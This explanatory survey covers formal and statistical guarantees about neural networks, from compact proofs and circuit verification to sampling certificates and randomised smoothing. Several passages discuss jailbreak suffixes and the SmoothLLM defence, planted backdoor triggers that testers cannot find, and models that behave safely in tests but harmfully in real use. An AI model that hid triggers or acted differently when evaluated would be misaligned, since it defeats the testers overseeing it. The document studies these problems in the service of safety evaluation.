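Branch-and-bound splits a problem into cases without using knowledge of the method a network has learned. Someone who knows the method can often skip most of the cases. In the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), replacing x with −x only swaps the two ReLUs, so a proof for x between 0 and 1 also covers x between −1 and 0. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for similar facts about how trained networks compute their outputs.

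Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such facts to construct proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million, and the models got 99.92% of them right on average. Gross and colleagues wanted to prove, for each model, a minimum share of all the lists that it gets right. Unlike local robustness, this property covers all possible inputs.

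Each proof consists of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from the weights and a general argument that the program never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The number of arithmetic operations in the calculation serves as the length of the proof.

### How the models find the largest number

Each model has a single attention layer, which gives each of the four numbers a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the layer uses them to average the four numbers' contributions to the output scores. Gross and colleagues found that a number's weight is about 3.4 times that of the number one below it, and that the layer mostly copies the number with the most weight. In the list (11, 11, 11, 12), the 12 therefore gets about 53% of the weight and each 11 about 16%. In most lists, the largest number gets a much larger share.

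The averaging makes it possible to skip most lists. Let m be the largest number, q the last one, and a and b the other two. The model is right if every wrong answer scores lower than m. Because the scores are weighted averages, a wrong answer scores lower exactly when a sum with one term per number is negative:

g(m) + g(a) + g(b) + g(q) < 0

Here g depends on m, q and the wrong answer, but not on which other numbers are in the list. The two simpler lists (m, a, a, q) and (m, b, b, q) have sums g(m) + 2g(a) + g(q) and g(m) + 2g(b) + g(q), and the average of these is the sum for the original list. So if the model is right on both simpler lists, it must be right on the original.

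A proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. There are 87,360 ways to choose a largest number, a last number and a third number below the largest, and each combination allows a few possibilities for how many times the numbers appear. For lists of ten numbers, brute force would have to check about 10¹⁸ lists, but there would still be 87,360 combinations.

The order of the numbers also slightly affects the scores, so Gross and colleagues assume the worst order. They had learned from studying the mechanism that position hardly matters in these models, so this assumption weakens the guarantee only a little.

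### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

They tried 102 proof strategies on every model. Brute force gives the exact accuracy but takes about four million times as many operations as the three-number proof. Even shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst case for the third. The last column of the table shows how many values someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behaviour, which is a measure of how much the explanation leaves open.

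| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Two at a time, with a correction | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Two at a time, without it | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds because it takes the minimum of each term separately, so two terms can use different values of a shared variable at once. The correction by Gross and colleagues addresses this by moving the part of one term that depends on the shared variable into the other term before taking the minimums. For the sum of y and −y, this gives the right answer, 0.

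Across the strategies, shorter proofs gave looser bounds and left fewer values unexplained. The bounds also depended on how accurate the explanation was. Some proofs treat the attention layer as having a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more weight. When such proofs were the same length, the bounds were tighter for models in which that pattern was more dominant.

This is evidence that understanding a model shortens proofs about it, but it comes from one toy task and models much simpler than language models. Gross and colleagues also could not find a much shorter proof for the part of the model that copies numbers.

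### Errors without structure

The attention weights come from multiplying several matrices, each of which has one dominant pattern and a small remainder that looks like noise. In the trained models, the remainders have little effect on the product. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the remainders combined in the worst possible way, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and they could prove only a trivial level of accuracy. They call this obstacle compounding structureless errors. Multiplying out the matrices avoids it but makes the proof longer again.

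A simple calculation shows why it gets worse in larger networks. Suppose a layer has n inputs, each with an error of size ε, and every weight is 1/√n or −1/√n with a random sign. Usually the errors mostly cancel, and each output has an error of about ε. In the worst case they all add up, giving

n × ε/√n = √n ε

With 4,096 activations per layer, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the worst-case error is 64 times the usual error after one layer and about 17 million (64⁴) times after four. Bounding the length of the error vector gives a better result, but that bound still roughly doubles with each layer. A known pattern in the errors could justify a tighter bound, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

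Later work has used compact proofs mainly to judge explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies them to networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, as in adding hours on a clock. Its new explanation of these networks led to shorter proofs and tighter bounds than earlier explanations did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for testing any explanation of how a network works, because a long proof or a loose bound suggests that the explanation is missing something.

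### Circuits with provable guarantees

A more modest aim is to prove that an explanation fits the network. Researchers often explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, a subset of the network's components that supposedly produces it. They usually test the circuit by holding all other components at constant values and comparing its outputs with the full network's on sample inputs.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with whole regions. They take a batch of images and prove that, for every image within a small distance ε of one of them, the circuit's output scores differ from the network's by at most δ. They join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the difference. Their search starts with the full network and tries to remove one component at a time, leaving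 it out only if the verifier can still prove the bound.

They tested this on small image classifiers for digits, everyday objects, traffic signs and TaxiNet, a dataset for guiding taxiing aircraft. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the tolerance throughout X. All the proved circuits stayed within it, by construction, and they were only slightly larger, with an average of 19 components for the object classifier compared with 16 for the sampled circuits. But each proved circuit took about 50 minutes to find, compared with a quarter of a second for a sampled one.

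Fixing the other components at zero is somewhat arbitrary, since they may never all be zero in practice. Hadad and colleagues therefore prove a second property, in which those components may take any values that inputs in a chosen region can produce.

Removing components one at a time can also leave a circuit larger than necessary. If two components cancel each other, removing either one changes the output, but removing both does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the circuit must satisfy both properties and the regions meet certain conditions.

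These guarantees show that a circuit behaves like the network on inputs near particular images. They do not explain what the circuit computes, and they depend on the same verifiers that work poorly on large networks.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply verifiers to language models, but only one layer at a time. They study substitute networks, which researchers use to translate a layer's activations into a short list of active features with labels such as "pathogens". They found these substitutes fragile, since replacing one word with a synonym could change most of the 20 strongest features in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

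Ladner and Althoff then bounded the difference between the substitute's output and the layer's for every point in a region built from reworded sentences. In an early layer, each number typically differed by less than 1. The bounds were larger in later layers, and loose proofs were not the only cause, because direct searches also found large errors there. Retraining one substitute reduced the proved bound by about 90%, but they could still guarantee continued activity for only two or three of its 20 strongest features.

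Verifiers can't yet track a set of inputs through all of GPT-2, so Ladner and Althoff built each layer's region from activations they had recorded. A new rewording could produce activations outside that region. As far as they know, their guarantees are the first formal ones for mechanistic interpretability of large language models.

### Estimating without proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, funded the work by Gross and colleagues, but it considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. ARC gave its reasons in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside their paper. A proof has to bound every interaction between parts of the network, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. It is also hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, mathematicians expect one in ten digits of π to be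 0, because the digits look random, but as of 2024 nobody had proved it.

AI systems that are good at mathematics can find proofs that people would miss, but they may not solve this problem, because a short proof with a tight bound may not exist.

ARC proposes using heuristic explanations instead. These give a best guess that assumes the network has no structure except what someone has pointed out. If one neuron detects early signs of a curve and passes them to another, a proof would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal, while a heuristic explanation assumes there is no such neuron until someone finds one. For the largest-of-four model, ARC produced a heuristic explanation that approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds.

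ARC compares explanations by adding the bits needed to state each one to the bits of surprise it leaves. Its example is a logic circuit that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin flips all landing heads, or 256 bits. Noting that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, takes 1 bit and lowers the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3) bits, for a total of about 107. Describing how one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

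### Estimating the chance of a rare output

Estimates matter most for failures too rare to appear in tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often random inputs make small language models choose a particular next token. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs per model and type of input. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, usually too few to see the token even once.

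One of their methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, works on the activations just before the readout function:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations each time.
2. Rescale the activations so that every direction has the same variance and different directions are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest rescaled list of activations that would make the model choose the target token, and note its direction.
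4. Split each recorded list into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and report the share of the n² combinations that would produce the target token.

The last step treats a and b as independent. Suppose the target appears only when both are extreme, and each is extreme for one input in 10,000. A sample of 65,536 inputs will contain about six or seven extreme values of a and as many of b, which is enough to estimate both probabilities. Multiplying them gives one in 100 million, even though the sample probably contains no input that produces the target. Checking the 4.3 billion combinations of a and b is also fast. For any b, the values of a that produce the target form an interval, so a program can sort the values of a and count how many fall inside it.

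Wu and Hilton tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of code and Spanish words. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the target likely and then corrects for having favoured them. Importance sampling depends on finding such inputs. If a model computed SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function, nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a given output, but treating the outputs as random would still give a good estimate of that output's probability.

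Uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other, as the product example for concept erasure showed. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), this can bias the method when the activations do not follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In the example above, suppose a hidden trigger makes both values extreme at once for one input in a million. The sample would probably contain no such input, and the method's estimate would still be about one in 100 million, a hundred times too low.

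### Progress in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a clearer goal, described in *Competing with sampling*. ARC conjectures that every network has a short explanation from which a program could estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling does in the same time. The program may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If it starts from an estimate of 0, checks 100 of 2ⁿ inputs and finds that the network outputs 1 each time, it may raise its estimate only to 100/2ⁿ without an explanation for the pattern. This rule is meant to address models that behave well on tests but badly elsewhere.

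A year later, ARC achieved part of this goal for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with means, variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. The program starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants in turn, up to a chosen order K, without running the network on any input.

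Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. The variance of z is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so z is also a standard Gaussian, and the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average from 10,000 random samples would typically give an error of about 0.006. In later layers the distributions are not exactly Gaussian, and the higher cumulants correct for part of the difference.

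Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε, their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of neurons per layer. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It also covers only the average error over random networks, so the error on an individual network can be larger.

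In experiments with ReLU networks that had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did. For rare events with probabilities near one in 570,000, its estimates had a relative error below 30% and took about as much computation as 5,695 samples.

Greater width improves these estimates, although it loosens worst-case bounds. In a wide random network, many small contributions partly cancel and their sum is close to Gaussian, so the method's average squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. Depth is still a problem, as the highest-order version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers.

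Training creates patterns in the weights that break the method's assumptions. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

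### What is lost without a proof

An estimate is an average-case prediction, so it does not rule out exceptions. It also rests on the assumption that no important structure has gone unnoticed, which is very hard to check. But some of the short proofs by Gross and colleagues guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003%. For large networks, any bound that can be proved may be too weak to be useful, which would leave an uncertain estimate as the better option.

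The assumption is most likely to fail when someone, or the training process, hides structure in the network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that reading its code reveals nothing beyond what it does on each input. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that analysing a model's weights could be hopeless if someone scrambled them in this way. ARC therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training.

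ARC also does not require that the resulting explanation be verifiable. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, an untrusted AI can supply a proof because a simple checker will reject a wrong one. If an explanation can't be verified, people would have to trust the process that produced it.

A LessWrong discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* raises the further difficulty that a model's hidden plans might have no effect on its performance in training. The search for explanations would then have to uncover those plans without also explaining countless other details that do not affect performance.

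The ARC researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which structure improves an estimate, and that continued failure to understand one would be "a huge red flag".

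## Certificates obtained by sampling

ARC's estimates use a network's weights, which outsiders often cannot see. Anyone who can run a system can instead test it many times and count the failures. If certain assumptions hold, the count bounds the failure rate, and the tester does not need to understand the network.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 3/n this is close to e⁻³, or about 5%, and for larger p it is smaller still. A tester who sees no failures can therefore state with 95% confidence that

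p ≤ 3/n

The 95% confidence level means that if p is above the bound, a clean record occurs at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular system's p is below the bound.

Three million trials without a failure bound the failure rate at one in a million, which still allows up to about 1,000 failures in a billion uses. To show that a self-driving car meets Dietterich's example of an acceptable risk, one death in a hundred million hours, testers would need 300 million hours without a death, which would take a thousand cars 34 years of driving day and night.

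*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the bound to tests of language models. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses them all has a failure rate below 0.57%, or one in 174. But a model with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 would also refuse all 520 about 95% of the time, so passing the test hardly distinguishes it from a model that never fails.

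Test prompts are also rarely independent. They often come in families built from one template, and a model that refuses one member will probably refuse the rest. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from roughly 0.6% to 2%.

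Testers need fewer trials if each one is more likely to expose an unsafe model. Kaur imagines an expert attack campaign that succeeds with probability 90% against an unsafe model and 10% against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Ordinary prompts that cause a failure once in 1,000 uses on an unsafe model and once in 2,000 on an acceptable one would need about 4,400 clean trials to lower the odds as much. The campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains. Testers have to know both of its success rates. They can measure the rate for unsafe models on a model they know is dangerous, but the rate for acceptable models is harder to establish.

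Importance sampling, which Wu and Hilton used on a model's inputs, can also reduce the number of trials needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to the model's answers. Testers sample from a second model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct the estimate for the difference between the two models. The experiments cover only single questions to models that answer without intermediate reasoning. The estimate can be too low if the second model rarely gives some of the harmful answers that the original gives.

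### Tasks with several steps

A clean record on single steps is weak evidence about a long task until testers know what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies dangerous tasks whose steps an agent must complete in order, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Testers start the agent from a prepared state before each step and record whether it completes that step.

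Suppose a task has four steps, and the agent fails all ten trials at each. At 97.5% confidence, its success rate could still be as high as 8.8% at every step. If any failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it must succeed four times in a row, and its chance of doing so from any given start is about one in 16,600. In 169 attempts, each at one step, such a run could begin at 166 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the same trials support the 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

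Both figures assume that the agent's chance of success in use never exceeds the tested rate, whatever has happened before. Suppose that in one deployment out of 100 a hidden circumstance makes every attempt succeed. Tests from fresh starts would measure a 1% success rate at each of two steps, which suggests a 0.01% chance of passing both on the first try, but the true chance is 1%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this assumed link between testing and use the "transport assumption" and point out that the tests do not check it.

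Small risks also accumulate over a long conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) groups turns into recurring modes of conversation to derive tighter bounds than multiplying the probabilities for single replies would give.

### Randomised smoothing

The bounds so far concern average failure rates, but randomised smoothing uses sampling to obtain a guarantee against every small change to an input. This is the local robustness that verifiers try to prove from the weights. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start with any image classifier f. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, run f on many noisy copies, and use the most common answer as the output of a new classifier, g.

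Let pA be the probability that f gives the top answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every image within a distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of the original. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

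The proof works by finding the classifier that would lose its majority after the smallest change to the image. With two classes, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If 99% of the noisy copies lie on the "dog" side, the boundary is 2.33σ, or 1.16, from the original image, and the attacker must move the image that far before half the copies cross over. Any other classifier with the same pA keeps its majority for changes at least up to that distance. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it holds for a network of any size.

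The distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. According to Cohen and colleagues, an attacker limited to a distance of 1 could change one pixel by its full range of 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8. If an attacker spread a distance of 1.16 evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value would change by less than one level. The certificate does not cover rotating the picture or putting a sticker on a road sign, since either usually changes the pixel values by far more.

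On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, smoothing gave certificates for a much larger network than other certified methods could handle at the time. Each row of the table uses the best noise level for its radius.

| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Nobody can compute pA exactly, so the program estimates a lower bound for it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per image. The certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Larger radii quickly become impractical because they require many more copies. Even if every copy gets the same answer, certifying a radius of 4σ at this confidence takes about 220,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

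### From images to text

Gaussian noise suits images because a pixel is still valid after its brightness changes slightly. A language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a token can't be changed slightly in the same way. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason certificates for text need a different kind of noise. Developers can count changed characters instead of measuring distance.

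SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes N copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Many jailbreaks rely on a suffix, a string of characters that an attacker has tuned to overcome the model's refusals, and a few typing errors may disable it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contains the formal certificate. If an altered copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, the chance that at least half of the copies fail is

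Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

summed over every whole number t from N/2 to N, where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence works 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.4 it works only 37% of the time, so voting helps only when most altered copies are already harmless.

The calculation of α assumes that the attack always fails once at least k characters of the suffix have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds. Success rates fell gradually as more characters changed, both for tuned suffixes and for attacks written in ordinary language. The paper proposes assuming only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε, and estimates success rates from real attacks.

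That is a more realistic assumption about the attacker, but the attacker can still make it false by tuning a suffix to survive typing errors. The theorem for images assumes only a limit on the size of the attacker's change.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to models that read images as well as text, and reports certified robustness against jailbreak-like attacks. A certificate normally requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is impractical when a large model must write an answer for each sample. The paper therefore includes scaling laws that predict how much the certified radius and accuracy fall with fewer samples.

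### What a user can bring a model to produce

Amo Alonso and Pavone also describe a way to certify which values of a feature, such as a text's formality, a user can get a model to produce. The method comes from *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), which treats the conversation as a control system whose inputs are the user's messages. The method needs no access to the model's weights or activations.

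They divide the feature's range into Q cells, for instance ten equal bands of a formality score between 0 and 1. Then they run J conversations with randomly drawn requests, called rollouts, and record the cells in which the final answers fall. It is enough to run

J ≥ max(Q, log(δ/Q) / log(1 − ε))

rollouts. With probability at least 1 − δ, they will then have visited every cell that a rollout reaches with probability ε or more. All J rollouts miss such a cell with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴶ, so the chance of missing any of the Q cells is at most Q(1 − ε)ᴶ. Setting this equal to δ gives the formula. For 10 cells, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, it gives 528 rollouts. With a single cell it gives about 3/ε, which is the bound for clean trials rearranged.

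In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues set ε to 0.05, which requires 104 rollouts. They repeated the procedure 200 times on Gemma3-4B, a small language model, and checked it against 10,000 sampled answers. The guarantee held as often as claimed, and about 40 rollouts would have been enough. A worked example elsewhere in the paper, with 8 cells and ε = 0.001, miscalculates the required number of samples as 2,204, apparently because it mixes two kinds of logarithm. The formula gives 5,073. With 2,204 samples, the bound on the chance of missing a cell is 88% instead of 5%.

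Cheng and colleagues wanted to know what users can achieve however a conversation begins, so they repeated the test from many opening messages and kept only the cells that could be reached from at least 90% of them. They asked Gemma3-4B for stories of a given formality and told it after each attempt whether the story was too formal or too informal. After five turns, the cells they kept covered barely half the range of formality. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the rest as "provably-not-reachable".

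That description is too strong, because the same model covered the whole range within five turns when the first request included five example stories. The sampled messages rarely reached cells outside the certified set. The certificate is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a way of prompting gives users enough control. It is weaker evidence of safety, since at ε = 0.01 a harmful output that occurs in one in 200 conversations may never appear in the rollouts.

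### When future cases differ from the trials

Such a certificate applies only to the distribution of inputs that the testers chose, and the same is true of the 3/n bound. Cheng and colleagues say that their guarantees do not carry over to a new distribution. Amo Alonso and Pavone write that such a certificate holds "independent of any particular prompt distribution", but this is true only in the sense that the formula works for any distribution the testers choose.

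Ordinary distribution shift can therefore remove the guarantee. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Suppose a system fails in situations that make up one in ten million test trials but half of real use. It has a 74% chance of passing three million trials without a failure, and it will then fail half the time in real use.

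If testers know that no kind of case is more than c times as common in use as in the trials, the bound becomes c × 3/n. They rarely know c. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. That comparison covers only ordinary users, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow the same comparison for attackers.

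An adversary chooses inputs deliberately rather than drawing them at random. A system with a failure rate of one in a million may still have a prompt that makes it fail every time, and an attacker who finds that prompt can send it repeatedly. Testers can search for such prompts too, but Srivastava proves a limit on their chance of success. If the unsafe inputs are scattered unpredictably and make up a share ε of the total, m queries find one with probability at most mε, even if the tester chooses each query based on the earlier answers. If one input in a million is unsafe, 1,000 queries find one with probability at most 0.1%. Someone who planted the unsafe behaviour may know exactly how to trigger it. Srivastava shows that, under a hardness assumption, it can be practically impossible for a tester to find the trigger without the planter's secret key.

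Randomised smoothing avoids this problem for small changes. The defender draws the noise and the theorem covers every change within the radius, so an attacker has to make a change larger than that radius.

The guarantee fails more completely when a system can tell a test from real use. A model that is always safe and a model that is safe in tests but harmful in every real use produce the same test results, so any estimate based on those results is the same for both. Their failure rates in real use are 0 and 1, so the estimate is wrong by at least a half for one of them, however many tests are run.

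Srivastava's theorem also covers models that occasionally give themselves away. Suppose a trigger for harmful behaviour is present with probability ε in each test and δ in each real use, and that it raises the average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, by L. In the worst case, the expected error of any estimate from m random tests is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

If the trigger is always present in use and causes the maximum harm, then δ = L = 1. If ε is one in a million, the error is still at least 0.22 after 100,000 tests.

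Testers can avoid the mismatch by drawing their trials from real use, such as a random sample of the system's answers. If they pick the sample after the system has answered, it cannot behave differently in the cases they will check. The bound then applies to the period and version they sampled. This method suits failures that people can tolerate while counting them, but a catastrophic failure would do its damage before anyone reviewed it.

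## What a theory of deep learning would have to supply

To trust a model beyond the samples they have checked, people need a reason to expect the same behaviour on untested inputs and after the next update. Belkin and others hope a theory of deep learning will provide such reasons. Two research programmes, learning mechanics and singular learning theory, are developing parts of such a theory.

### Five requirements

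Suppose the property P in a guarantee is that a language model never helps anyone make a pathogen, and developers hope to secure it by limiting something inside the network. They would need five things from a theory:

1. Quantities that people can measure in a large network and that determine the behaviour. LiSeCo's probe reading is measurable, but toxic text can follow a harmless reading.
2. A prediction of which internal structure training will produce. Without one, developers have to search every new network from scratch, and they may miss a second mechanism that has the same effect.
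3. Error bounds that hold under distribution shift. Any theory of something so complex will be approximate, and the cases in X include inputs unlike the training data.
4. Bounds that compose across layers, because an error in one layer becomes part of the next layer's input.
5. Stability under further training. The measured quantity has to keep its meaning after an update, or the theory has to predict how it changes.

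A short calculation shows how easily composition fails. If each layer adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the error it receives by at most K, the total after L layers can reach

ε(1 + K + K² + … + Kᴸ⁻¹)

With 32 layers, the worst-case error is 32ε if K = 1 and about four billion times ε if K = 2. If K = 0.9, it stays below 10ε for any number of layers. The structureless errors that Gross and colleagues encountered are of this kind, small in practice but enormous in the worst case.

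### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory is emerging and will resemble physics. They call it learning mechanics, because training moves a network's weights much as forces move an object. They point out that the process is fully observable, since anyone who trains a network can record every weight and activation. The obstacle is complexity, but they offer five lines of evidence that simple laws exist.

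First, theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. If they leave out nonlinear steps such as ReLU, the simplest case has two weights whose product u should match the strength s of a pattern in the data. When the weights start out equal and training takes tiny steps, the product follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

If u starts at 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.04, while a pattern of strength 1 is still less than 1% learned. Larger linear networks also learn strong patterns before weak ones, at least from suitable starting points. These results predict which structure forms and when, but they apply to networks that can compute only weighted sums.

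Other results describe infinitely wide networks. If designers divide the output of a very wide network by the square root of its width, theorists can predict the result of training accurately, but the activations inside hardly change, so the network learns no new features. Dividing by the width itself lets the network learn features but makes the mathematics much harder. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning (further training of a finished language model) is close to the first case. If so, the activations should change little, and a probe fitted before fine-tuning should still work afterwards.

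A third kind of evidence consists of empirical laws. A network's loss on new text falls as a power of its size, the amount of data and the amount of computation, although nobody can yet calculate the exponents in advance. Another law is that when researchers train real networks on all the data at once, the largest curvature of the loss rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays there. On a simple loss of ½cw², which has curvature c, one training step changes w to (1 − ηc)w, so w swings ever more widely if c exceeds 2/η. A rougher law links the weights of a trained network's first layer to the average gradient outer product, the same kind of matrix that Beaglehole and colleagues use to find concepts.

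Fourth, theorists have worked out how some training settings should change with a network's size, so engineers can find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Finally, different networks often learn similar things. Image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The activations of language and vision models also become more alike as the models improve, although how alike they are depends on how researchers measure it.

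All these quantities are measurable, and some predict a network's average loss very well, but none determines whether a model will help with a pathogen. Simon and colleagues also list formally defining a "feature" as an open problem, so the theory cannot yet predict which features a language model will have.

Research on very deep networks is relevant to composition because it examines how to scale each layer's contribution. In many networks, each layer adds a correction to the activations instead of replacing them. Suppose designers divide each correction by the number of layers, L, and let c be the largest factor by which a correction, before this division, can magnify a difference in the layer's input. An error then grows by a factor of at most (1 + c/L)ᴸ, which never exceeds eᶜ. For c = 2 and 100 layers, the factor is about 7. If designers divide by √L instead, the worst-case factor is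 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, although errors would typically still grow only about sevenfold if the layers pushed them in random directions. Simon and colleagues say it is not yet clear which scaling is more important to study. A guarantee would also require proof that training keeps c small.

They want learning mechanics to be fundamental (derived from the basic equations of training), mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. Usefulness includes providing "rigorous foundations for AI safety work". Humility means stating where the theory breaks down, which they expect to happen in many small, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. Physicists routinely accept such limits, but these limits matter more for safety because someone who plants poisoned examples in the training data is deliberately creating one of these special cases.

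Simon and colleagues describe research that favours "accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds". This preference is reasonable because classical learning theory produced guarantees for simple models, but deep networks perform far better than those guarantees can explain.

### Doubts about the programme

Simon and colleagues answer five objections, including that decades of work should have produced a theory by now if one existed. They reply that the most informative networks are recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. They concede to other critics that getting from today's solvable networks to language models will take a long time, but they think partial theories are already useful.

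A third objection is that people care about a model's high-level behaviour, which equations about weights can't describe. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its goals and personality to psychology, and they expect to need all three. Some people would prefer a theory of data, and Simon and colleagues answer that both theories are necessary. Others expect AI to understand itself before humans understand it. Simon and colleagues think breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI, and that anyone who oversees AI will need a theory humans can follow.

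*Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, is less hopeful. The reviewer finds the case that some theory will exist stronger than the case that it will be broad or useful. In the reviewer's view, learning mechanics has so far mostly explained things people already knew. The main exception is the rules for reusing learning rates, which engineers could have found by experiment or with toy models. A guarantee is always about a particular network, so the objection that matters most for control is that learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", let alone a rigorous way to audit one. Simon and colleagues leave that job to mechanistic interpretability.

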